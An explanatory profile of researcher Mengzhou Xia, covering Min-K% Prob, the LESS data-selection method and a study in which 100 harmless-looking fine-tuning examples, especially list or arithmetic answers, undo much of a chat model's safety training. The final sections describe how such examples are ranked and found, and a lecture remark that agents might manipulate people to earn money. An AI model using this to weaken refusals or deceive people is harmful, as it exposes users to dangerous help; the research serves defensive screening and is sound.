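# Mengzhou Xia on data selection and harmless fine-tuning data that breaks safety

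## Who Mengzhou Xia is and what her research asks

Mengzhou Xia is a computer scientist who studies how to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly picking a likely one. Most of her research is on how to train good models on a university's budget, and a smaller part is on safety. In her best-known safety work, she, Luxi He and Peter Henderson showed in 2024 that a hundred harmless-looking training examples can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

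Xia earned a bachelor's degree at Fudan University in China and a master's at Carnegie Mellon University, where she worked with Graham Neubig, mostly on machine translation and on transferring skills from one language to another. She then did a PhD at Princeton under Danqi Chen. The biography beside her 2024 research statement, *Pre-training and Aligning Language Models*, also lists internships at Meta AI, Microsoft Research and Bloomberg AI. She finished the PhD in 2025 and went to OpenAI. In late September 2026, Chen's lab page still listed her as being at OpenAI and as an incoming assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department.

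### From raw text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining. A training program runs the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch, it adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, a little better. After "The official mascot of Princeton University is a", a well-pretrained model should give "tiger" a high probability. Pretraining is the expensive stage. In a 2025 lecture with the same title as her thesis, *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*, Xia said that pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, took 1.5 million hours on H100 chips and cost more than $3 million. That much computing would occupy Princeton's cluster for about four months.

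A pretrained model continues text, so when asked for Princeton's mascot, it may well produce three more quiz questions instead of an answer. The later stages of training correct this by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a smaller dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, such as the mascot question with the response "The official mascot is a tiger."

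Safety tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. On one of Xia's slides, a user asks how to sabotage someone's car so that it won't start, and developers want the model to refuse. In another example on the same slide, a user asks about fun things to do at the weekend, and the answer is a barbecue restaurant. This second exchange is benign data, a training example with no harmful content.

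Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. For the mascot question, the lecture pairs an answer about a tiger with one about a "wise squirrel", and training should make the tiger answer more likely relative to the squirrel answer. Developers often use preference pairs to teach refusals too.

### Loss, gradients and the rest of the vocabulary

All of these stages need a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability. If the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61. The loss on a whole response is the average over its tokens.

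The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the model, that shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. In a toy model with two weights and a gradient of (3, 4), raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.04. Training therefore lowers both weights.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, such as gradients, point the same way, on a scale from -1 to 1, regardless of their lengths. The gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because the second is twice the first. The gradient (3, 4) scores 0 against (-4, 3), which is at right angles to it, and -1 against (-3, -4), which points the opposite way.

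A training step on one example also changes the loss on other texts. Suppose the training example has the gradient (3, 4), a test question has the gradient (6, 8), and the step size is 0.01. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives 18 + 32 = 50, so the step should lower the loss on the test question by roughly 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the test question's gradient were (-6, -8), the same step would raise its loss by about 0.5. Researchers call this estimate the influence of one example on another. LESS, Xia's method for choosing training data, ranks examples by a refined version of this estimate.

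Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, whose product has the same shape as the original. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

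The last term, attack success rate (ASR), comes from safety testing. It is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a stated judge. If a model answers 30 of 200 such requests, its ASR is 15%. The judge may be a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", or another language model that reads the whole response. The choice can change the ASR a good deal, because a response that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway is scored as a refusal under the phrase list, though a careful reader would count it as a successful attack.

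### Min-K% Prob: what token probabilities can reveal

A method that Xia helped to develop in 2023 puts token probabilities to direct use. Companies rarely disclose what text they trained on, and Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, a paper with Xia among its authors, asked whether an outsider could find out from the model's probabilities alone. Their hypothesis was that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. So their score, Min-K% Prob, ignores most of the text. It takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

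$$\text{Min-K\% Prob}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{Min-K\%}(x)} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *E* is the number of tokens selected. A score close to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose two texts have ten tokens each and k is 20, so only the two least likely tokens in each text count. In both texts, the model gives eight of the tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. Only the probabilities of the other two tokens differ between the texts.

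| | Two least likely tokens | Average log-probability, all ten tokens | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.25 and 0.20 | -0.77 | -1.50 |
| Text B | 0.05 and 0.02 | -1.16 | -3.45 |

With a threshold of -2.5, the method would label A as seen and B as unseen. Min-K% Prob separates the two texts by 1.96, while the ordinary average separates them by only 0.39 because the eight unremarkable tokens dilute the difference.

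To test the method, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called WikiMIA. Its unseen texts are 394 Wikipedia articles about events, all created after the start of 2023, and its seen texts are 394 event articles from before 2017. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across five models Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, against 0.67 for the best rival, which was simply the loss on the whole text. (The "7.4%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative; the difference is five hundredths.)

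Every seen text in WikiMIA is at least six years older than every unseen one, so a method could do well by telling old articles from new ones without detecting anything about training. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer co-wrote both this paper and the Min-K% Prob paper. When seen and unseen Wikipedia texts came from the same period, Min-K% Prob scored 0.517 on the largest Pythia model, barely better than chance. When the unseen articles dated from August 2023 or later, it scored 0.719, almost exactly the original average. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the original set-up, so they considered the evidence inconclusive on whether dates alone explained the earlier result.

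Later work suggests that Min-K% Prob's success on WikiMIA comes mostly from the difference in dates between seen and unseen texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared held-out Wikipedia text with Wikipedia text from after 2023. Neither set was in the model's training data, yet methods such as Min-K% Prob told them apart. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on which words appear in each WikiMIA text, without using a language model. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts, it caught 94.7% of the seen ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published method that used a language model, a successor to Min-K% Prob. When *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) deleted the years from WikiMIA's texts, the AUC of Min-K% Prob fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

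The same objection applies to the paper's most striking claim, that GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books. Shi and colleagues set their threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, and reached an AUC of 0.88. They then tested 100 books from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books, and the method flagged more than half the excerpts from nearly 90 of them. But those 100 books, like the memorised ones, all predate 2023, so a method that only detected older prose would flag them too. On the books dataset from the same paper, Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 using only word counts, or 0.80 when they kept authors from appearing in both the training and test data. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did.

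One experiment in the original paper avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues inserted test questions from four public datasets into the training data of a seven-billion-weight model, and held back other questions from the same datasets for comparison. Min-K% Prob reached an average AUC of 0.86, but the plain loss alone reached 0.84, so Min-K% Prob added little. Making the learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller lowered the AUC on one of the datasets from 0.91 to 0.64.

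The best-controlled figures come from *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by a different group. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and matches seen and unseen texts on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. A word-count classifier scores 0.50 on it, which is chance, as intended. Min-K% Prob averages 0.66, the plain loss 0.65, and the best of the 18 methods only 0.68. On pretraining data, the case Min-K% Prob was designed for, it scores 0.57. The signal is real but far too weak to establish whether a model trained on a particular text, and looking only at the rarest tokens adds very little.

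### More performance from fixed compute

Min-K% Prob is something of a side project. The aim throughout Xia's thesis work, stated in its title, is to raise the Pareto frontier, the curve of the best performance available at each level of training compute. The usual way to get a better model is to use more compute, which moves along the curve. Xia wants to get a better model from the same compute, and she calls techniques that do this "compute multipliers".

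Her lecture covers three of them. The first is model compression, in which the developer gets a model of a certain size by cutting down a larger one instead of training from scratch, as Xia did in Sheared LLaMA. The second is data selection, which keeps the amount of training data fixed but chooses better examples, as LESS does. The third is a new training objective, which changes the formula for the loss but leaves the data and the model as they were. Her example is SimPO, a simpler method of preference tuning. Compression requires that somebody has already paid to pretrain the larger model, but this is hardly a drawback for a university group, since Meta had paid for the pretraining and made the weights available to download.

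### What she has said about safety

Xia's views on safety appear near the end of the same lecture, on a few slides about future work. The slides contain only headings with an example or a reference, which is too little to infer a worked-out position.

Xia gives the most support for the statement "Language models are easy to jailbreak!" Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer requests that its safety training should make it refuse. She cites three papers that she co-wrote: the benign-data study, one on jailbreaking open models by exploiting how they generate text, and one that uses pruning to test how brittle safety training is. She adds, citing another group's assessment of DeepSeek R1, that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, can give malicious users more detailed and better-organised help.

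Xia's remarks on agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, are more speculative. She warns that agents may find shortcuts to their goals, such as manipulating people to earn money, but cites no experiment for this. She then asks, "How can we systematically identify and evaluate idiosyncratic or harmful behaviors?" and suggests "AI monitoring AI!", beside a sketch in which one system makes decisions and another provides feedback. She does not say how the monitor would work or why anyone should trust it. She takes no position in the lecture on regulation or catastrophic risk.

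Xia says more about identifying harmful behaviour in the earlier part of her lecture, on data. There she describes LESS as a general method for finding the training examples that bring out a specific behaviour in a model, such as answering questions in Bengali or complying with a request it should refuse.

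## Choosing training examples for a target skill with LESS

LESS is for developers who want a model to be good at a particular skill but have only a handful of examples of it, plus a large pool of mixed instruction-tuning data, some of which would help. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a pool of about 270,000 examples from four public datasets. FLAN V2 and CoT supply 100,000 each, mostly older language-processing exercises phrased as instructions, and the CoT answers include the reasoning. Dolly and Open Assistant add about 70,000 open-ended requests with human-written answers. The task is to pick the 5% of this pool, about 13,500 examples, that best teaches the target skill.

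LESS compares every candidate in the pool with this handful of examples, called the anchor set. The paper takes its target skills from three tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to elementary mathematics. In TyDiQA, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage written in one of nine languages. BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The anchor sets hold 285 examples for MMLU, 9 for TyDiQA (one per language) and 69 for BBH.

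### Influence as a product of two gradients

The estimate of influence in the previous section, which multiplied two gradients together, comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. This treats the loss as a straight line over a short enough distance. Let *g* be the gradient of a candidate training example, *g′* the gradient of an anchor example and Δθ the change in the model's weights during one training step. The loss on the anchor example, ℓ′, then changes by roughly

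$$\Delta\ell' \approx g'\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the same multiply-and-add calculation. In plain gradient descent, a step on the candidate moves the weights against its gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,g$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$\Delta\ell' \approx -\eta\,(g'\cdot g)$$

So the candidate that lowers the anchor loss most is the one whose gradient has the largest inner product with the anchor's gradient. The derivation doesn't require the two examples to share a topic or even a language. An earlier method, TracIn (2020), used the same formula to find mislabelled training examples, and Xia and colleagues adapted the formula to choose data.

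The model trains on each example once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), so an example's influence over a whole run is the sum of its influence in each epoch. But the weights after the first epoch depend on the training data, which the developer is still trying to choose. The formula also scores each example independently of the others, so two copies of a useful example get the same high score, although the second teaches the model very little.

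### The procedure, step by step

LESS avoids the circularity with a warm-up. It trains the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, after each one. It then uses these four checkpoints in place of those from the eventual training run. When the data was selected using gradients from the base model before any warm-up, Llama-2-7B averaged 46.2 over the three tests, hardly better than the 46.0 for random data. With the warm-up, it averaged 49.3.

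LESS then computes a vector for every example in the pool at each checkpoint. The vector is the ordinary gradient for anchor examples, and for candidates it is the step that Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, would take. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This stops weights with consistently large gradients from dominating the step. The adjustment helped only slightly. When the warm-up used the whole pool, selection averaged 50.5 with Adam's steps and 49.7 with plain gradients.

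Even with LoRA, each vector has 135 million entries for Llama-2-7B. LESS shrinks it to 8,192 entries by multiplying it by a random matrix of 1s and -1s. Random projections into enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products, a result known as the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The vectors for the whole pool then fit into 17.7 gigabytes.

The score of a candidate is a weighted sum of cosine similarities over the *N* = 4 checkpoints:

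$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{\eta}_i\,\cos(g'_i,\ \Gamma_i)$$

Here *g′*<sub>i</sub> is the anchor's gradient at checkpoint *i* and Γ<sub>i</sub> is Adam's step for the candidate. The weight is the average learning rate in that epoch, since training moves the model further when the learning rate is high. If the target has subtasks, LESS averages the anchor gradients within each subtask, scores the candidate against each average and keeps the highest score. A candidate that helps a lot with Bengali but not with Finnish therefore still ranks high. LESS selects the top 5% of candidates as the training set.

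LESS uses cosine similarity instead of the inner product from the derivation because the inner product favours short answers. An example's gradient is the average of the gradients for each token in its answer. Longer answers have smaller gradients, probably because the token gradients partly cancel. The inner product can therefore rank a short answer highly even if its gradient is poorly aligned with the target. When Xia and colleagues tried it, the selected answers for TyDiQA averaged 20 tokens, compared with 105 in the pool, and the model scored 52.3, slightly below random selection. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the gradient and raised the score to 56.2. It does not remove the bias entirely, since the answers it selected for MMLU still averaged only 15 tokens.

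An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model has two weights and two checkpoints, with average learning rates of 0.02 and 0.01. Candidate A has a short answer and a large step, while candidate B has a long answer and a small step.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor gradient | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| A's step | (10, 0) | (5, 0) |
| B's step | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3) |
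| Inner product, A / B | 30 / 4.8 | 20 / 2.5 |
| Cosine, A / B | 0.60 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 1.00 |

With inner products, A scores 0.02 × 30 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.80 and B scores 0.02 × 4.8 + 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.121. With cosines, which LESS uses, A scores 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.020 and B scores 0.02 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.029, so LESS would pick B.

### What 5% of the data achieved

Xia and colleagues tested three models. The last column below gives results when Llama-2-7B chose the data for another model.

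| Model and test | Untuned | Full data | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS 5%, chosen by Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.3 | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 46.2 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
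| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

LESS beats random selection in all nine rows. The paper puts the margin at 2 to 5 points, but it is smaller in four rows, and only 0.6 for Llama-2-13B on MMLU. LESS beats the full dataset in five of the nine rows, including all three for Mistral-7B. However, every kind of tuning lowered Mistral's MMLU score, so LESS beat the full dataset there only by causing a smaller drop.

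Training on the anchor set alone rarely works. Llama-2-7B scored 52.8 on TyDiQA after training on the nine anchor examples, about the same as after training on 13,500 random examples, but on BBH the same approach left the model worse than no tuning.

For some skills, discarding 95% of the pool is a mistake. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, LESS scored 21.0 and random selection 17.0, but training on the full dataset scored 30.5. The CoT part of the pool has many similar problems, and a 5% budget leaves most of them out.

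The last column shows that a small model can choose data for a larger one, which can save money. On TyDiQA, both of the other models did better with data chosen by Llama-2-7B than with data they chose themselves. But transfer can fail. When three models from the Pythia family chose TyDiQA data for Llama-2-7B, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 on random data.

The paper's best-known example is a Bengali question from TyDiQA that asks when Bengal was divided, with a passage containing the answer, 1905. Two simpler methods, one matching words and the other comparing the model's internal representations, picked Bengali text for the wrong tasks, filling in a missing word and classifying hate speech. LESS's top pick was an English question that asks in which year researchers showed that a quantum computer was possible, with a passage containing the answer, 1998. LESS selected an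 example of the same task despite the different language, as the derivation allows.

However, the score doesn't measure whether an example is correct. For the BBH task on sport, one of the top picks answers that peanuts are vegetables because they are legumes. Like the task, it gives the model a claim to judge, and that shared form is enough to give it a useful gradient.

### Does lower loss mean more skill?

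LESS chooses data to lower the loss on the anchor set, but developers care about correct answers. The method depends on lower loss leading to more correct answers.

Xia had earlier found good evidence that loss tracks skill in models that have only been through pretraining. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints from six of Meta's OPT models, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. They compared each checkpoint's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss, with its accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Small and large models with the same perplexity had about the same accuracy, so loss predicted skill better than size did. All six models had trained on the same data, and none of the tasks required a long written answer.

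The same study also shows that a lower loss on correct answers does not always bring higher accuracy. At first, training raised the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect options alike. Accuracy rose only when these probabilities began to diverge. LESS uses only the loss on correct answers, so it cannot distinguish these two phases.

In the LESS paper, Xia and colleagues concede that the relationship between loss and accuracy is "much more obscure" after instruction tuning. They plot both over training and find that accuracy does not always rise as loss falls. They suggest that long answers are one reason, since a model can assign a high probability to each token of a reference answer and still go wrong when it writes its own.

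Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested separately whether similarity to the anchor set predicts loss and whether loss predicts test scores. They sorted about 200,000 examples into ten bins by similarity to the anchor set, trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each bin, and measured loss and test scores. With LESS's gradients, the loss on the anchor set rose steadily from the nearest bin to the farthest, as LESS's derivation predicts. With two representations that need less compute, the loss barely followed the order of the bins. But in the nearest bin, one of these two, from an off-the-shelf text encoder, gave better test scores than LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss, so loss is a poor guide to skill when choosing among good candidates.

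### Cheaper rivals and a better selection rule

The other low-compute representation in that experiment was RDS+, from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It uses hidden states, the vectors that a model computes internally for each token before it makes a prediction. RDS+ averages them over the whole example, giving later tokens more weight, and compares the averages by cosine similarity. It needs no gradients or warm-up. A simpler version that the LESS paper had tested, using only the last token, did worse than random selection.

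When each method selected 10,000 examples from 200,000, RDS+ averaged 46.4 over seven tests, LESS 44.2, and a random sample balanced across data sources 42.2. RDS+ also takes less compute than LESS, but nearly four-fifths of its lead comes from one coding test with 148 problems, on which it scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. On the other six tests, RDS+ averaged only about half a point higher, and on one of them, TyDiQA, LESS scored five points higher. All these scores come from single training runs.

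The stronger argument for RDS+ is that it can handle larger pools. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples, the average score for RDS+ rose to 50.5, while LESS required too much compute for them to run. Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on one A100 chip to compute the gradients for 270,000 examples. That time grows in proportion to the pool, so 5.8 million examples would take roughly 1,000 hours. Hidden-state methods are still improving. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports gains of about 1.5 points over RDS+ from compressing the representations, when choosing up to 100,000 examples from two million.

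Ivison and colleagues replaced LESS's selection rule with round-robin selection, which takes the closest remaining candidate for each anchor example in turn. Nayak and colleagues compared the rules while keeping LESS's gradients fixed, and found that taking the candidates with the highest maximum score consistently did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks. This is probably because the top-ranked candidates are close to only a few of the anchors, leaving the others unrepresented. The rule they tested is similar to LESS's but not identical, since it takes the maximum over single anchor examples, while LESS averages within subtasks first. BIDS, a 2024 method from Qirun Dai and colleagues, addresses the same imbalance when a developer wants several skills at once. It balances the influence scores across skills, using a selection rule that Ivison and colleagues describe as similar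 to round-robin.

With round-robin selection, LESS's gradients gave the best scores on three of the five tasks in Nayak and colleagues' main experiment, which used between 500 and 10,000 training examples. The advantage over random selection shrank as the number of examples grew, and random selection often matched the targeted methods at the upper end of that range. Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the advantage, in which the main term that depends on the number of examples *B* is proportional to *B*<sup>-1/d</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 examples to 10,000 lowers that term by less than 0.04%, so the theorem explains the shrinkage only if the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have, so the experiments are better evidence here.

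The ranking of methods also depends on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to Dolci Instruct, a newer and more carefully curated collection, RDS+ and the text encoder often matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and coding. LESS stayed ahead on TyDiQA with every model they tried.

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, keep the gradients but compute only those of the output layer, the last matrix *W* in the model, which turns hidden states into predictions. For one token the gradient is

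$$\nabla_W \ell_t = (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state, *p*<sub>t</sub> lists the probabilities the model gives to every possible token, and *e* has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. If the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.5 and "tiger" is correct, the error for "tiger" is -0.5, and the errors for all the wrong tokens add up to 0.5. The model has computed all of this by the time it makes its prediction, so there is no need for the expensive backward pass that a full gradient requires.

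On one A100, LESSER takes an estimated 3.16 hours to process a pool of 197,000 examples, compared with 56.16 hours for LESS. Across four models, five tasks and three budgets, its scores differ from those of LESS by an average of 1.3 points in either direction, and from those of random selection by 2.6. LESSER and LESS choose almost entirely different data, sharing only about 360 of the 5,000 examples selected for Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues found that batches from the two selections still push the model in similar directions, much more so than batches from RDS+ do, which suggests that many different sets of examples can teach the same thing.

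LESSER uses the base model with no warm-up, although omitting it made LESS almost useless in the original experiments. The two pipelines differ in several other ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not test which of these differences lets LESSER skip the warm-up.

### When LESS is worth its cost

For a single skill, LESS saves little or no computing. It runs every example in the pool forwards and backwards through the model at four checkpoints, which is as many passes as training on the full pool for four epochs. In *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a Princeton University post, the LESS team says the total time is lower than that of training on everything, but the number of passes makes a large saving unlikely. The benefit of LESS is that it sometimes produces a better model.

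Once the pool's gradients are stored, selecting data for another skill takes less than a minute, plus the time to compute gradients for the new anchor set. The same approach can screen a dataset for examples that would weaken a model's refusals. Selecting data with a smaller model can reduce the initial computation. Nayak and colleagues found that data selected for Llama-2-7B with either of two 135-million-weight models worked at least as well as randomly selected data on every task, and sometimes better than data selected with Llama-2-7B itself. Data selected with a Pythia model of similar size was often no better than random, so developers should test a small selector before relying on it.

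LESS, with round-robin selection in place of the original rule, therefore makes most sense for a developer who wants several specialised models from one pool of a few hundred thousand examples, with a few thousand training examples for each. The case is strongest for tasks like TyDiQA, where LESS performed best in experiments by three separate groups. LESSER is now the sensible first choice for a single skill, and RDS+ for a pool of millions of examples. However, Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ justified its extra computing over random selection only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. Whichever method they choose, developers should also test the untuned model and a model trained on a random sample, because on some tasks one of the two will be just as good.

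## Finding harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on entirely harmless data can make it answer dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with two safety-tuned models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, then tested it on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share scoring 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. After training on Dolly, one of the datasets in LESS's pool, the share was 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5. The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so careless training does not explain the increase in its harmful answers.

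Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned that attackers might search harmless-looking datasets for the examples that do the most harm. Defenders have reason to run the same search before training.

### Two ways to rank a dataset

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) presents two methods for ranking harmless examples by how much they are likely to weaken a model's refusals. Both compare each example with an anchor set of ten harmful requests and harmful answers, all about illegal activities.

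The screening method that needs less compute takes the model's final hidden state at the last token of each answer and ranks candidate examples by cosine similarity to the harmful anchors.

The other screen is a simplified version of LESS, with harmful answers as the target. He and colleagues computed gradients only at the start of training, and only over the first ten tokens of each response, because the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing. They also added a second anchor set, which pairs the same ten requests with safe answers. The score is closeness to the harmful answers minus closeness to the safe ones:

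$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}} = g(z)\cdot(g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}})$$

Here *g(z)* is the candidate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and the other two vectors are the averages over the harmful and safe anchors. In the second form, anything the harmful and safe answers share, such as their topic, cancels out.

Suppose the model has two weights, the harmful anchor is (0.6, 0.8), and the safe anchor is (1, 0). Candidate A has the gradient (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by its length gives (0.8, 0.6). Its closeness to the harmful anchor is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its closeness to the safe anchor is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80.

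| Candidate | Scaled gradient | Closeness to harmful | Closeness to safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| C | (-1, 0) | -0.60 | -1.00 | 0.40 |

With the harmful anchor alone, A would rank first and C last. But training on A raises the likelihood of the refusal almost as much as that of the harmful answer. Training on C lowers both likelihoods, and lowers the refusal's more. With both anchors, B ranks first, C second and A last.

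### What 100 examples did

Luxi He and colleagues used each screen to pick 100 examples, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them, and sent the model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that scored 5. Before this fine-tuning, the model had an ASR of 0%. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five random seeds.

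| Training data | ASR, Alpaca (%) | ASR, Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 ± 8.6 | 8.2 ± 5.0 |
| 100 chosen by hidden states | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 31.8 ± 6.0 |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 53.3 ± 17.4 |
| Full dataset | 34.6 ± 9.2 | 44.8 ± 8.2 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an ASR of 65.8%, so the selections from Alpaca did about as much damage. The last row is not directly comparable, because He and colleagues trained on the full datasets for fewer epochs and in larger batches. When answers were checked against a list of refusal phrases instead of scored by the GPT-3.5 judge, the ASR for the hidden-state selection from Alpaca was 94.6% rather than 71.0%, partly because the judge gave lower scores to vague or repetitive answers.

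The examples selected from Alpaca using Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened other models' refusals. With the hidden-state selection, the ASR was 71.8% for Llama-2-13B-Chat (28.8% with random examples), 57.0% for Llama-3-8B-Chat (25.9%) and 49.3% for Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct (34.2%).

### Lists and arithmetic

The selected examples look harmless. One asks for five ways to motivate yourself, another for three planets in the solar system, and another for the sum of 2 and 6. The top examples selected from Alpaca using hidden states were all lists. Of the 100 selected using gradients, 45 asked for a list. When He and colleagues used anchors about hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the selected examples were arithmetic or unit conversions.

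To check whether format matters on its own, they drew 100 list examples and 100 arithmetic examples from Alpaca at random. These gave ASRs of 39.4% and 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for ordinary random examples. They then rewrote the answers in randomly selected examples as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start, and the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the most informative experiment in the paper because the requests stayed the same and only the form of the answers changed.

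### Where the screens fail

Without the safe anchor, the gradient screen does not work. The 100 Alpaca examples that it ranked as least similar to the harmful answers gave an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the most similar. The gap was larger on Dolly, with 47.9% for the lowest-ranked examples and 4.9% for the highest-ranked. One possible reason, illustrated by Candidate C in the worked example, is that an example can point away from harmful answers and still push the model away from refusing. Adding the safe anchor cut the ASR for the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples to 3.8%. But the lowest-ranked Dolly examples still gave 17.5%, about twice the figure for random ones, so a low score does not guarantee that an example is safe.

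The hidden-state screen failed on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Its highest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 18.3% and its lowest-ranked 47.3%. The gradient screen, with both anchors, got the order right:

| Training data | ASR (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.4 |
| 100 random examples | 41.0 ± 17.5 | 21.0 ± 1.4 |
| 100 highest-ranked | 53.4 ± 4.0 | 21.0 ± 2.0 |
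| 100 lowest-ranked | 19.4 ± 16.0 | 19.2 ± 1.7 |

He and colleagues describe the low-ranked examples as still helpful and much less harmful. The claim that they are helpful is weaker, because accuracy after training on them was only 0.8 points above the untuned model's, or four questions out of 500. The examples may have done less harm partly because they taught the model less.

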